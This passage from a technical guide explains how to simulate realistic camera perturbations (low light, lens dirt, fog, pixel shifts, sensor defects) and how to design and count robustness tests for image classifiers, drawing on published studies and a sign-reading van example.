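s(1 − s)kμ + (1 − s²)r.

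Yoshimura and colleagues estimated the constants from bursts of 100 photographs of a colour chart, which any engineer with access to the camera can take. With this correction, the detector's score rose from 40.9% to 44.6%. The formula does not work for brightening, because the required variance becomes negative and a program can't subtract random noise.

For many cameras, noise matters more than darkness. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a driver-assistance camera in a miniature test setup produced similar images in all but the two darkest of 12 lighting conditions, probably because it adjusted its exposure. If a camera gets a quarter of the light and amplifies the signal four times, the picture is as bright as before but has twice the photon noise. A test for dusk should therefore vary the light and the amplification separately.

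Published ranges are a weak substitute for measurements. The benchmark in *RAW-Adapter* (2025) scales raw data by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.4 for low light and between 3.5 and 5 for overexposure. These ranges are sensible for studying hard cases, but they leave out the factors between 0.4 and 3.5, which would cover most of the van's driving.

A single gain, offset or exposure factor applies to the whole image, so it can't represent a moving shadow or glare. The shadow of a branch darkens part of a sign and adds edges that can look like part of a digit. To approximate it, one can let s vary across the image, for example 0.2 inside the shadow and 1 outside, and make the shadow's position another parameter. Glare adds light instead of scaling it. *RAW-Adapter* models glare as y = x + F plus noise, where F is one of ten recorded or simulated flare patterns.

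### Dirt and weather

Dirt on a lens or windscreen blocks some of the light from the scene and sends some light of its own to the camera. Blending the image with a mask describes both effects:

x' = (1 − αm)x + αmc.

The mask m is a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, α is the opacity of the dirt, and c is its colour. For α = 0.6 and c = 0.3, a white pixel of 0.9 in the middle of a spot becomes 0.54 and a dark one of 0.1 becomes 0.22. The dirt multiplies the difference between them by 1 − α, reducing it from 0.8 to 0.32. The program should blend in linear light because light adds up before the camera applies its tone curve.

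The mask needs soft edges because dirt close to the camera is out of focus. If the lens opening is 3 mm wide and a speck sits 50 mm in front of it, the speck blurs into a disc about 3/50 = 0.06 radians wide. A 0.6 m sign at 30 m is 0.02 radians wide, so the disc is three times as wide as the sign. A speck 1 mm across is a third as wide as the opening, so it blocks at most a ninth of the light from any point. Small specks on the van's windscreen therefore look like a faint veil over the whole sign, and only dirt wider than the lens opening can hide anything completely.

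With soft masks, "15% of the sign covered" needs a definition. A workable one is that αm averages 0.15 over the sign's pixels.

An engineer can measure real masks by photographing a white board and a black board through a dirty windscreen, and the white board through a clean one. In linear light, the photograph of the black board equals αmc at each pixel. Subtracting it from the photograph of the white board through the dirty windscreen, then dividing the result by the photograph through the clean one, gives 1 − αm. Twenty dirty windscreens provide twenty masks, and α can scale each one up or down.

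Most published masks are cruder. *DeepXplore* simulates dirt with several tiny rectangles that can only darken the image. In the formula, m is 0 or 1 and c is black. The rectangles have sharper edges than any speck near the lens, and they leave out the pale film that dust produces in sunlight. Neither passing nor failing this test therefore shows whether a classifier can cope with real dirt, such as dust on a windscreen.

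Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, simulate dirt with 30 to 100 soft-edged spots on a 1024 × 1024 pixel image, with a peak strength of 100 to 200 out of 255. The soft edges are an improvement, but these spots also only darken the image. The simulated camera is on a spacecraft landing on a comet, and Gallon and colleagues chose the number of spots to make the darkening noticeable rather than to match measured dirt.

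Results depend heavily on the mask. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, laid 36 images of dirt and five of rain over street photographs and ran six object detectors on them. One detector, based on ResNet50, had an average precision of 88% on clean images. Depending on the mask, it scored between 78% and 88% with dirt and between 21% and 87% with rain, so a test with only one rain mask could have shown almost no effect or a very large one.

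*fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia et al., 2022) builds masks for 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images from opaque, nearly white pixels. Crosses, short lines and pairs of dots represent raindrops, single pixels represent snowflakes, and clusters of eight represent hail. The masks fooled three networks on 30% to 82.5% of the images. But the snow mask is a regular grid that replaces about 150 of the 1,024 pixels, so it doesn't look much like snow. The results show that these networks are sensitive to isolated bright pixels, but give little information about how they would perform in real winter weather.

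The most common mistake in such masks is to fix the colour c. The same mud is dark against a bright sky and glows when the sun hits the windscreen from the front, so c should depend on the scene's lighting. Water drops need a different function because each drop acts as a lens, bending light from elsewhere in the scene into that part of the image.

Weather between the camera and the sign has its own formulas. For fog, *RAW-Adapter* uses

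y = tx + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance to the object, A the brightness of the fog and β its density. All parts of a traffic sign are at nearly the same distance, so fog amounts to a gain of t and an offset of A(1 − t) in linear light. The density is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. For a sign 30 m away, t is 0.74 at a visibility of 300 m and 0.17 at 50 m, which turns the van's row for moderate fog into a range for t. Falling snow follows the same blend as dirt, with flakes in place of spots, and rain streaks add light to the image.

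### Shifts

Moving the whole image by u rows and v columns gives each pixel the value that was u rows above it and v columns to its left:

x'(i, j) = x(i − u, j − v).

For the van, u and v range from −3 to 3 pixels, which is the measured error of the detector that crops the signs. The formula leaves two things unspecified, and either can cause failures unrelated to position.

One problem with shifts is what to put in the strip they uncover. Moving a 32 × 32 crop by three pixels horizontally and vertically leaves 183 of its 1,024 pixels, or 18%, without a value. Programs fill them with black, repeat the edge, mirror the image or wrap it around from the other side, and the van's camera would produce none of these. The best solution is to cut a shifted crop from the full frame, which contains the real surroundings. If only the crops exist, the engineer can overwrite the same border strip without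 moving the picture, as a control. If the classifier still fails, the fill is the cause.

The other problem is shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, mixes neighbouring values. For a sideways shift by a fraction f it computes

x'(j) = (1 − f)·x(j) + f·x(j − 1).

At f = 0.5, each shifted pixel is the average of two neighbours, so a row of alternating black and white pixels becomes uniformly grey. A half-pixel shift therefore also blurs the image, unlike a whole-pixel shift. Shifting by half a pixel and back gives (x(j − 1) + 2x(j) + x(j + 1))/4, which blurs the image without moving it. If the classifier fails on that image too, the blur alone is enough to cause the failure.

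Shifts are also better applied in the full frame. If the software shrinks a sign from 128 pixels to 32, moving the crop by one pixel in the frame moves the sign by a quarter of a pixel in the classifier's input, with no extra interpolation.

Moving one object over its background is a different perturbation. If the van drives a metre further to the left, a sign 30 m ahead moves by about 0.033 radians in the camera's view and a hedge 100 m ahead by 0.01. The sign slides across the hedge by more than its own width, so the classifier sees different leaves behind it. No shift of the whole image can produce this. The function needs a cut-out of the object O, its mask M and a background B without the object:

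x' = (1 − M')B + M'O',

where M' and O' are the mask and the object after the move. On an MNIST digit the two kinds of shift look the same apart from the border, because the background is black everywhere.

B is hard to obtain because the original photograph doesn't show what was behind the object. With a fixed camera, an engineer can photograph the scene with and without the object. Otherwise a program has to fill in the missing part, and a smudge there may affect the classifier. Cut-outs also tend to keep a thin rim of the old background, and the object's shadow has to move with it. As a control, one can cut the object out and paste it back in its original place, which should not change the classifier's output.

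### Dead, stuck and hot pixels

Three kinds of sensor defect often go by the name "dead pixel":

| Defect | Value in the raw data |
|---|---|
| Dead | 0 in any light |
| Stuck | The same value in any light |
| Hot | clip(g(tL + tD + b)) |

Here L is the light, t the exposure time and g the amplification. D is a leakage current and b a fixed offset, and both are zero in a healthy pixel. A hot pixel still responds to light but is too bright, and the excess brightness grows with exposure time and amplification.

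Most published tests use black dots, but hot pixels are the most common defect to develop in use. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025) reports that five studies of ageing cameras found no fully stuck pixels. In another study, raising the camera's sensitivity from ISO 100 to ISO 1600 increased the number of noticeable defects from 34 to 250. The same sensor can therefore show few defects in daylight and many at night, so the test should use the same t and g for the defects as for the lighting.

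Pixel defects can also be intermittent. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) lists 65 defective pixels on one astronomy sensor. Only 24 were hot or cold, meaning they responded far too strongly or too weakly to light. Another 24 flickered or had excess readout noise, effects that a fixed pattern of dots can't reproduce.

To set the range, one can estimate how many defects build up over the camera's life. Jöchl and Uhl quote a formula for the usual type of sensor,

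defects per year per mm² = 0.105 · S^(−3.03) · ISO^0.506,

where S is the pixel size in micrometres. A 1920 × 1080 sensor with 3-micrometre pixels has an area of 18.7 mm², so at ISO 400 it would gain about 1.5 defects a year, or 15 in ten years. The van's limit of five pixels, which came from inspecting returned cameras, might therefore be too low for an old van. The formula is only a rough guide, since the growth rates that Jöchl and Uhl measured on eight cameras agreed with it only in part. Many cameras also hide known defects by filling them in from their neighbours, and what matters for the test is the defects this correction misses.

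The defect should be added to the raw data because the camera's software spreads it. Each sensor element sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The software estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels, so one bad value affects several pixels. Compression spreads it further. Jöchl and Uhl cite a case where two defects within a 5 × 5 pixel block affected a 16 × 16 block.

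Resizing then dilutes the defect. When software averages a 1920 × 1080 frame down to 224 × 224, each new pixel combines 8.57 × 4.82, or about 41, source pixels. Blacking out one pixel in the finished frame can therefore change a value in the classifier's input by at most 1/41 of the full range, or about 6/255. A defect in the raw data can cause a larger change, because colour reconstruction spreads part of the error to neighbouring pixels. The table gives the largest change on a white surface, assuming plain averaging, the sRGB curve and the simplest method of colour reconstruction.

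| Defect | Largest change to one input value |
|---|---|
| One black pixel in the finished frame | 6/255 |
| One dead green element in the raw data | 9/255 |
| One dead red or blue element in the raw data | 16/255 |
| One black row in the finished frame | 53/255 |
| One black pixel in the 224 × 224 input | 255/255 |

Blacking out one pixel in the classifier's input, as in the last row, simulates a patch of about 41 neighbouring sensor pixels failing at once. Using this to test for dead pixels is a common mistake, because a network that fails the test may still be safe with real defects. A failed row of sensor pixels is a more realistic danger because it leaves a visible line across the whole input.

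These numbers change with the resizing method and the size of the crop. Bilinear resizing without averaging first uses only four source pixels for each new one. At this scale it would skip about 90% of dead pixels and give the rest far more weight, so the test has to use the same resizing code as the van. The van also crops signs before it resizes them. If a sign is 64 pixels wide in the frame and the classifier takes 32, each new pixel averages only four source pixels, and one black pixel can change it by 64/255. Dead pixels therefore affect distant signs most, because those signs need the least shrinking.

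Engineers who have only finished photographs can approximate the raw data by undoing the tone curve and keeping one colour per pixel, following the colour filter's pattern. They then insert the defects, reconstruct the colours and reapply the curve.

### The order of several perturbations

When changes occur together, the program should apply them in the order in which light and data pass through the system. Ceccarelli and Secci sort camera failures by the part that causes them, which gives most of the sequence:

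1. Scene: convert to linear light, move objects, change the illumination, add shadows, then fog or falling snow.
2. Windscreen and lens: add dirt, drops, flare and blur.
3. Sensor: apply the exposure time, add photon noise, insert hot pixels, add electronic noise, amplify and clip, then insert dead or stuck pixels.
4. Camera software: correct known defects, reconstruct the colours, apply the tone curve and compress.
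5. Classifier software: shift the crop, resize it and scale the numbers as the network expects.

Applying the functions in the wrong order produces images that can't occur. If a program inserts a pixel stuck at white and then halves the light, the pixel turns grey, although a real stuck pixel would stay white because it doesn't respond to light. For headlights at night, *RAW-Adapter* computes lx + F plus noise, which darkens the scene x by a factor l and adds the flare F at full strength. Computing l(x + F) instead would dim the headlights along with the street.

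The order in which the functions are applied also determines what moves together. Dirt and dead pixels stay fixed in the frame, so a sign moving through the scene passes underneath them. When the crop moves, the dirt and dead pixels move with the sign. A program that adds dirt after shifting the crop always puts the dirt in the same part of the classifier's input, where the network might learn to ignore it.

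### Perturbations learned from data

Some effects have no usable formula, such as low sun shining through a greasy windscreen. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the function from pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the effect. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, a group of networks that they train together:

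1. An encoder takes both images of a pair and summarises the difference as a short list of numbers z.
2. A generator g takes the clean image x and the list z and tries to reproduce the altered image.
3. Training reduces the error of the reproduction and also keeps z close to a normal distribution that a third network predicts from the clean image alone.

After training, the altered image is no longer needed. The perturbation family is the set of all g(z, x) for which z lies within ε of the centre of that distribution, measured in units of its spread. The allowed values of z again form a norm ball, but here a small change in z can alter the lighting of a whole room.

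The radius comes from the data. For 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage on CIFAR-10 images, Wong and Kolter used radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of real pairs. A safety test would need a radius that covers more than 75%.

Wong and Kolter propose two checks on pairs held out from the generator's training. The first tests coverage by searching the ball for the z whose output is closest to the real altered image. The remaining distance averaged 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 changes and 0.006 for a collection of about 1,000 scenes under 25 kinds of lighting. The second tests whether random draws resemble real changes by averaging the distance over many values of z, which gave 0.029 and 0.049, respectively.

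These distances may be larger than they look. If they are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, then 0.005 corresponds to a typical error of 0.07 per value, or 18 brightness steps. That is more than twice the usual ball radius of 8/255, so a classifier that is right on every generated image could still be wrong on a nearby real one.

For the van, an engineer could photograph parked signs from a tripod at different hours, since any movement between the two photographs would become part of the learned effect. Before using the generator, the engineer should check several things on signs and places left out of training:

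- The largest distances matter more than the average, which can hide a whole type of glare that the generator never produces.
- The distance should be clearly smaller than for the best-fitting gain and offset. Otherwise the simple formula is good enough and easier to understand.
- The classifier's margin should be similar on the real image and on the closest generated one.
- People should look at random outputs and at those that cause errors, because a generator that covers every real change may also produce images that no camera would record.

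The last check affects how to interpret a failure. Wong and Kolter trained a classifier directly on the altered CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 87.7% of altered test images correctly. When an attack chose the worst z within the radius of 10.2, accuracy fell to 17.8%. Some of those errors may be real weaknesses that the test images didn't reveal, and others may come from unrealistic outputs. A tester can tell them apart by trying to reproduce the failure with a real camera.

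## Running the tests and counting the failures

An engineer who has a function T(x, θ) and a range for θ has to decide which settings of θ to test. Exhaustive search tests all of them. Random search draws settings from a distribution and estimates how often the classifier fails. Worst-case search looks for the setting with the lowest margin, because a single failure may be enough to reject the classifier. The choice of method depends mainly on how many settings there are.

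### Trying every setting

Shifting an image by up to four whole pixels in each direction allows nine vertical and nine horizontal offsets, which gives 81 images. A single black pixel in a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 possible positions. The table shows how long a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would need to try every version of one test image.

| Perturbation | Versions of one image | Time |
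|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 4 pixels each way | 81 | 0.08 seconds |
| One black pixel | 50,176 | 50 seconds |
| One black pixel combined with every shift | 4.1 million | 68 minutes |
| Two black pixels | 1.26 billion | 15 days |
| Three black pixels | 2 × 10¹³ | 670 years |

If the classifier is right on all 81 shifted images, this proves, without a verifier, that no whole-pixel shift in the range causes an error on this photograph. The proof does not cover half-pixel shifts or other photographs. Testing every position of a single black pixel on 1,000 images takes 14 hours, and testing every pair of positions takes 40 years.

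The count also depends on whether the engineer inserts the defect in the full sensor image or in the crop. A 1920 × 1080 sensor has about 2.07 million elements, which form about 2.1 trillion pairs. The van's 32 × 32 crop has only 523,776 pairs of pixels, and testing them all takes less than nine minutes. But the van's range goes up to five dead pixels, and the crop has 9.3 trillion sets of five.

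For sets that large, a greedy search for the worst case takes little compute. It tries every position for the first black pixel, keeps the one that lowers the margin most, then tries every position for the second, and so on. On a 224 × 224 image, placing three black pixels takes about 150,000 runs, or two and a half minutes. The search can miss pixels that do harm only together, such as three that bridge a gap in a digit.

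### Grid search for rotations and shifts

Angles and brightness factors vary continuously, so a tester cannot try every value. With only two or three parameters, a tester can run a grid of evenly spaced values instead. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared such a grid with random draws and a gradient search. They rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to roughly 10% of their width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for 775 settings. The gradient search used 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the angle and the two shifts.

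| Accuracy of an ordinary network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random setting per image | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Worst setting on the grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Trying ten random settings lowered accuracy more than the gradient search did on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random setting.

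To find out why gradient search worked poorly on rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's loss against the angle and shift. The plots had many low peaks, and gradient search stops at the first peak it reaches. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. Gradient search works much better in a norm ball, where earlier studies had found that the peaks it reaches are about equally high. Having few parameters seems to make low peaks harder to escape, but it also makes a grid search practical.

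Shifting and rotating leave empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. To check whether losing content outside the frame caused the failures, they padded the images with black before altering them, so that nothing was lost, and trained networks on the padded images. The worst grid setting still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

A grid can miss failures between its points. The ImageNet grid leaves 12 pixels between neighbouring shifts, so the true worst-case accuracy could be below 31.42%. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used a finer grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts, which lowered accuracy only slightly. A tester can make the same check on a sample of images and add points around the settings with the lowest margins.

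Grids stop being practical as parameters are added. At ten values each, three parameters need 1,000 runs per image and six need a million.

### How many random draws are enough

Random draws suit larger families, and they answer a question that a grid does not, namely how often the classifier will fail. The calculation is the same as for the number of recordings behind the van's ranges. If the classifier fails on a share p of all draws, N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most δ when

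N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

To be 95% confident (δ = 0.05) that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 draws without a failure. A limit of 0.01% requires 29,956 draws. For a small limit p, the number is about 3/p. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 draws for the 0.1% limit. The tester should choose the plan before starting.

The formula assumes independent draws, so each test image needs a new photograph as well as a new perturbation setting. The 3,000 images made by perturbing each of 100 photographs 30 times are not independent draws. Suppose the classifier misreads 1% of signs whatever the perturbation. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the 100 photographs include none of those signs, in which case the tester would see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1% when it is 1%.

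The result also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. If the van's classifier fails whenever the brightness factor is below 0.35, uniform draws between 0.3 and 1.6 give a failure rate of 3.8%. The rate could be much higher for a van that works mostly at dusk, and zero for one that works only at midday.

If engineers retrain the classifier on the failures, they need new draws for the next test. A clean result on the old draws no longer supports the bound, because they fitted the classifier to those draws. Making claims about many conditions at once also requires more draws per condition. If an engineer makes a separate 95% claim for each of 20 conditions, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 64%. Using δ = 0.05/20 for each condition keeps the overall risk at 5% but raises the number of draws per condition from 2,995 to 5,989.

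Sampling can also show which individual predictions are fragile. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, estimate the probability that a realistic change to an input would alter its prediction. An insurer could use this to send borderline applications to a person. They consider the method suitable only for inputs with few dimensions. Sampling the parameters of a perturbation family may avoid much of that limit, since the tester needs a realistic distribution only for a few parameters, such as brightness and angle, and not for every pixel. Their measure counts changes in the prediction whether or not it was correct, so a classifier that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly robust.

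### Covering pairs of perturbations

Six perturbations at five levels each have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. If most failures involve only one or two perturbations, a much shorter list of tests can suffice, as long as it includes every pair of levels for any two perturbations. Software testers call such a list a covering array. Here 25 tests are enough, and this is the minimum because any two perturbations have 25 pairs of levels and each test includes only one of them.

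To build the list, number the levels from 0 to 4 and let a and b each run from 0 to 4. In each of the 25 tests, set the six perturbations to levels

b, a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b,

subtracting 5 until each number is below 5. The levels of any two perturbations determine a and b, so every pair of levels occurs in exactly one test.

The 25 tests cover only 500 of the 2,500 possible triples of levels. If a failure occurs only at particular levels of dim light, dirt and shift, the tests have a one in five chance of covering that combination. A similar construction covers every triple with 125 tests.

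If level 0 means "no change", one of the 25 tests in the short list uses the unaltered image and each of the other 24 applies five perturbations at once. The resulting pictures may be unreadable even for people, and a failure gives little indication of which pair caused it. Running every pair by itself, along with each single change and the unaltered image, takes 240 + 24 + 1 = 265 tests. A classifier can process that many images in well under a second, so the longer list is usually better for images. The 25-test version is more useful when each test is expensive, such as a drive on a test track.

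*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea to check whether a dataset includes enough operating conditions. Its example has three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), three road surfaces (stone, mud, tarmac) and two road shapes (straight, curvy). Each pair of these categories forms a table, and the three tables have 9, 6 and 6 cells, 21 in all. Scenario coverage is the share of cells with at least one image in the dataset.

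One image of a sunny, straight stone road and one of a rainy, curvy tarmac road fill six cells, so coverage is 6/21, or 29%. Adding a cloudy, curvy mud road raises it to 9/21, or 43%. Nine well-chosen images are enough for full coverage, while covering every combination of three conditions takes 18. The measure helps find gaps, but a cell counts as filled whether it has one image or a thousand, and coverage does not depend on whether the classifier classifies the images correctly.

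### Averages, worst cases and thresholds

Cheng and colleagues also propose a measure of robustness. For each image, it takes the perturbation from a fixed list that reduces the network's score most, then averages these changes over the test set:

(1/n) · Σₓ minᵢ [s(Tᵢ(x)) − s(x)].

Here n is the number of images, s(x) is the score for the correct answer, and Tᵢ is the i-th perturbation on the list, at a fixed strength. In the paper's example, a network assigns a probability of 0.91 to the correct label for an image of a car. The most damaging of three perturbations, a one-step gradient attack, lowers that probability to 0.69, so this image contributes −0.22.

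Suppose the largest drops on two other images are 0.05 and 0.60. The average drop over the three images is then 0.29, which looks moderate even though one image lost 0.60. The size of a drop also does not show whether the answer became wrong. The car image is still classified as a car at 0.69, but a drop of 0.05 can change the answer for an image that started with a tiny margin. A tester who uses this measure should list the largest drops separately and record the margin after each perturbation.

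Average accuracy is the share of perturbed images that the classifier gets right. Worst-case accuracy is the share of original images that it gets right under every perturbation tried. Two classifiers can score the same on one measure and very differently on the other. For example, a test might apply 20 shifts to each of 100 images of signs. Classifier A misreads ten of the signs under every shift and makes no other errors. Classifier B misreads every sign under two of the 20 shifts. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, but the worst-case accuracy is 90% for A and 0% for B.

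B may be no more dangerous than A. A van's camera captures the same sign in many frames, at different positions, so a majority vote over the frames could remove most of B's errors, but not A's, because A misreads the same ten signs in every frame. If the system acts on a single frame, or an attacker can choose the position, worst-case accuracy matters more.

Adding settings to a test can lower worst-case accuracy but cannot raise it, so two classifiers' worst-case accuracies are comparable only if both were tested on the same settings. Training can improve average accuracy while hardly changing worst-case accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training of their ImageNet network, accuracy under random settings rose from 63.39% to 68.60%, but accuracy under the worst grid setting rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%.

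The failure threshold is the smallest change in one parameter that makes the classifier wrong, such as the first angle at which it misreads a sign. Testers can compare this threshold with the measured operating conditions. If the threshold for a sign is 9° and the camera never tilts by more than 4°, the classifier has a margin of at least 5° for that sign.

Finding the threshold by repeatedly halving an interval is risky because the failures may not be contiguous. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a classifier often form separate groups. Suppose a sign fails at 9° and 10°, passes from 11° to 20° and fails from 21° on. A halving search between 0° and 30° starts at 15°, where the sign passes, and then tests only larger angles, so it misses the failures at 9° and 10°. Stepping up from zero in small increments would find the failure at 9°. The change at which the first 1%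 of signs fail is a better summary than the average threshold, which has the same weakness as the average score drop.

One can also plot the error of a whole test set as a perturbation grows. Levene and Harris (2026) do this in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, using random noise at 100 increasing strengths. At each strength, they repeat the test with new noise and record an error level that 95% of the runs should not exceed. The curve shows how far the noise can grow before the error starts to climb quickly. They average the error over all the images, so some images may fail long before that point.

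### Early campaigns and their large failure counts

*DeepXplore* searches for errors without labelled images. It takes three networks that do the same job and a starting image on which they agree, then changes the image by gradient steps until one network disagrees with the others. With lighting changes alone and 2,000 starting images per network, it found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of three ImageNet networks, and between 1,720 and 1,930 for each of three driving networks.

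These counts mean that nearly every starting image led to a disagreement. They don't show that the networks fail under nearly all lighting, because the search looks for lighting that makes the networks disagree. They also don't show how much the brightness had to change. *DeepXplore* warns that the number of such images is a poor measure of test quality, since tiny changes to one failure produce many more with the same cause. The method also can't find an error that all three networks share.

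*DeepTest* (2017) tested three networks that choose a steering angle from camera images. It altered the images with blur, brightness and contrast changes, rotation, scaling, shearing, shifts, and artificial rain and fog. Because a small difference in steering is harmless, it counted a failure only when the squared steering error on an altered image exceeded λ times the average squared error on unaltered images.

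At λ = 5, *DeepTest* reported 6,339 failures, and a manual check classed 130 of them as false alarms. One network in fog accounted for 4,112 of the failures. The total also depends heavily on the choice of λ:

| λ | Failures from simple changes | Failures in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 |

The fog result is fairly solid because thousands of failures remain at the strictest setting. The result for simple changes could support almost any conclusion, depending on the threshold. An engineer should therefore set the threshold before seeing the counts, based on the steering error the car can tolerate.

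Both tools also tried to increase neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates. The idea came from software testing, where testers try to run every line of code. In one *DeepXplore* experiment on MNIST, pursuing coverage made the altered images more varied but reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. Cheng and colleagues object that whether a single unit activates usually has little connection to the network's final answer. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust*, examined the idea on a detector of people in crowds and counted an altered image as a bug only if it significantly reduced performance. Coverage of perturbation settings and operating conditions is easier to interpret, since an engineer can see which combinations haven't been tested.

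### One-pixel shifts

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) applied one fixed one-pixel transformation to each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and counted how often the predicted class changed. They did not search for a shift that would change the prediction. In the worst case, nearly 30% of the predictions changed.

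The failure rate depended on how the image was shifted. Moving the crop within a larger photograph changed predictions for 6.1% to 6.8% of images on three networks from the PyTorch library, which is a lot for a change that nobody can see. When the photograph was shrunk and placed on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed 18% to 20% of predictions. The networks had not seen small pictures on black backgrounds in training, and the crop test is closer to what a camera produces.

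Azulay and Weiss trace much of the problem to subsampling, such as when a layer keeps only every second value. A one-pixel shift can move a feature from a kept position to a discarded one. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, the subsampling steps combine to a factor of 60, so only one shift in 3,600 should preserve the internal features exactly. A grid of shifts can therefore give misleading results if its spacing matches the network's subsampling factor, because it tests only the shifts that the network handles best. Testing every whole-pixel shift over a small range avoids this.

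In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the crop test on newer networks. They measured how often a random shift of a given size leaves the predicted class unchanged, and how often all shifts of that size do.

| Network | 1 pixel, random shift | 1 pixel, every shift | 9 pixels, random shift | 9 pixels, every shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
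| OpenCLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |
| AFC | 99.05% | 97.28% | 96.57% | 87.67% |

Training on very large collections of images did not make OpenCLIP or DINOv2 fully stable under shifts. OpenCLIP was no more stable than the much older ResNet-50. At nine pixels, DINOv2 would change its answer on about 4% of images if each were tested with one random shift, but on 16% if all the shifts were searched.

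AFC's architecture is designed to keep the prediction the same after a cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. When a real camera moves, new scenery enters the frame instead, and AFC's prediction still sometimes changed under such shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports about 99% consistency for a vision transformer under cyclic shifts, including shifts by fractions of a pixel. The transformer was also more robust to realistic shifts than similar models, but the 99% figure covers only cyclic shifts.

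### Person detection and robot policies

A detector has to find objects as well as name them, so accuracy is not the only way to count its failures. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, tested several person detectors under common image changes. They also used stereo images, which show how far away each object is, to add haze and defocus that vary with distance. Some changes that people could barely see made detection collapse.

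Their measure accounts for the detector's sensitivity setting. A detector gives each possible person a strength between 0 and 1 and reports those above a threshold. If haze pushes a real person's strength below the threshold, an operator can lower the threshold, but the detector will then raise more false alarms. In the images most affected by moderate blur and haze, keeping the person detected meant accepting 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image. A detector that had raised one false alarm in 10,000 images would now raise between one in ten images and ten in every image. These figures come from the worst examples and don't measure how common such failures are.

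Researchers now run similar tests on robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a set of simulated tasks in seven ways. The table gives the success rates of four policies under five of these alterations.

| Policy | Unaltered | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Lighting | Sensor noise | Object layout |
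|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.3% | 31.6% |

The first three policies look almost equally good on unaltered tasks, but their weaknesses differ greatly. However, some of the changes were large, such as moving the camera to twice its original distance or a long way around the scene, which matters little for a robot whose camera is fixed.

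Fei and colleagues also examined why some policies passed. When they blacked out the main camera but left the one on the robot's wrist, three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of trials, so the wrist camera explains much of their resistance to lighting changes. Rewording the instructions did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, but the policy made little use of them. With a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the instruction named a different object, its success rate fell almost to zero because it tended to keep handling the original one. A test of harmless changes should therefore include some changes that ought to alter the answer.

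Another experiment tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two changes acted independently, each would reduce success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present. For example, a policy that succeeds in 95% of unaltered trials, 80% in dim light and 70% with noise would succeed in 0.80 × 0.70 / 0.95, or 59%, with both. The measured success rates were consistently lower than these predictions, so an engineer can't safely estimate the effect of a combination by multiplying the results of separate tests.

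The full benchmark has 10,030 tasks at five levels of difficulty. Fei and colleagues set the levels according to how often four representative policies succeeded, so any decline in those policies' success from level to level partly results from how the levels were defined. A physical scale, such as degrees of camera rotation, would be easier to compare with operating conditions.

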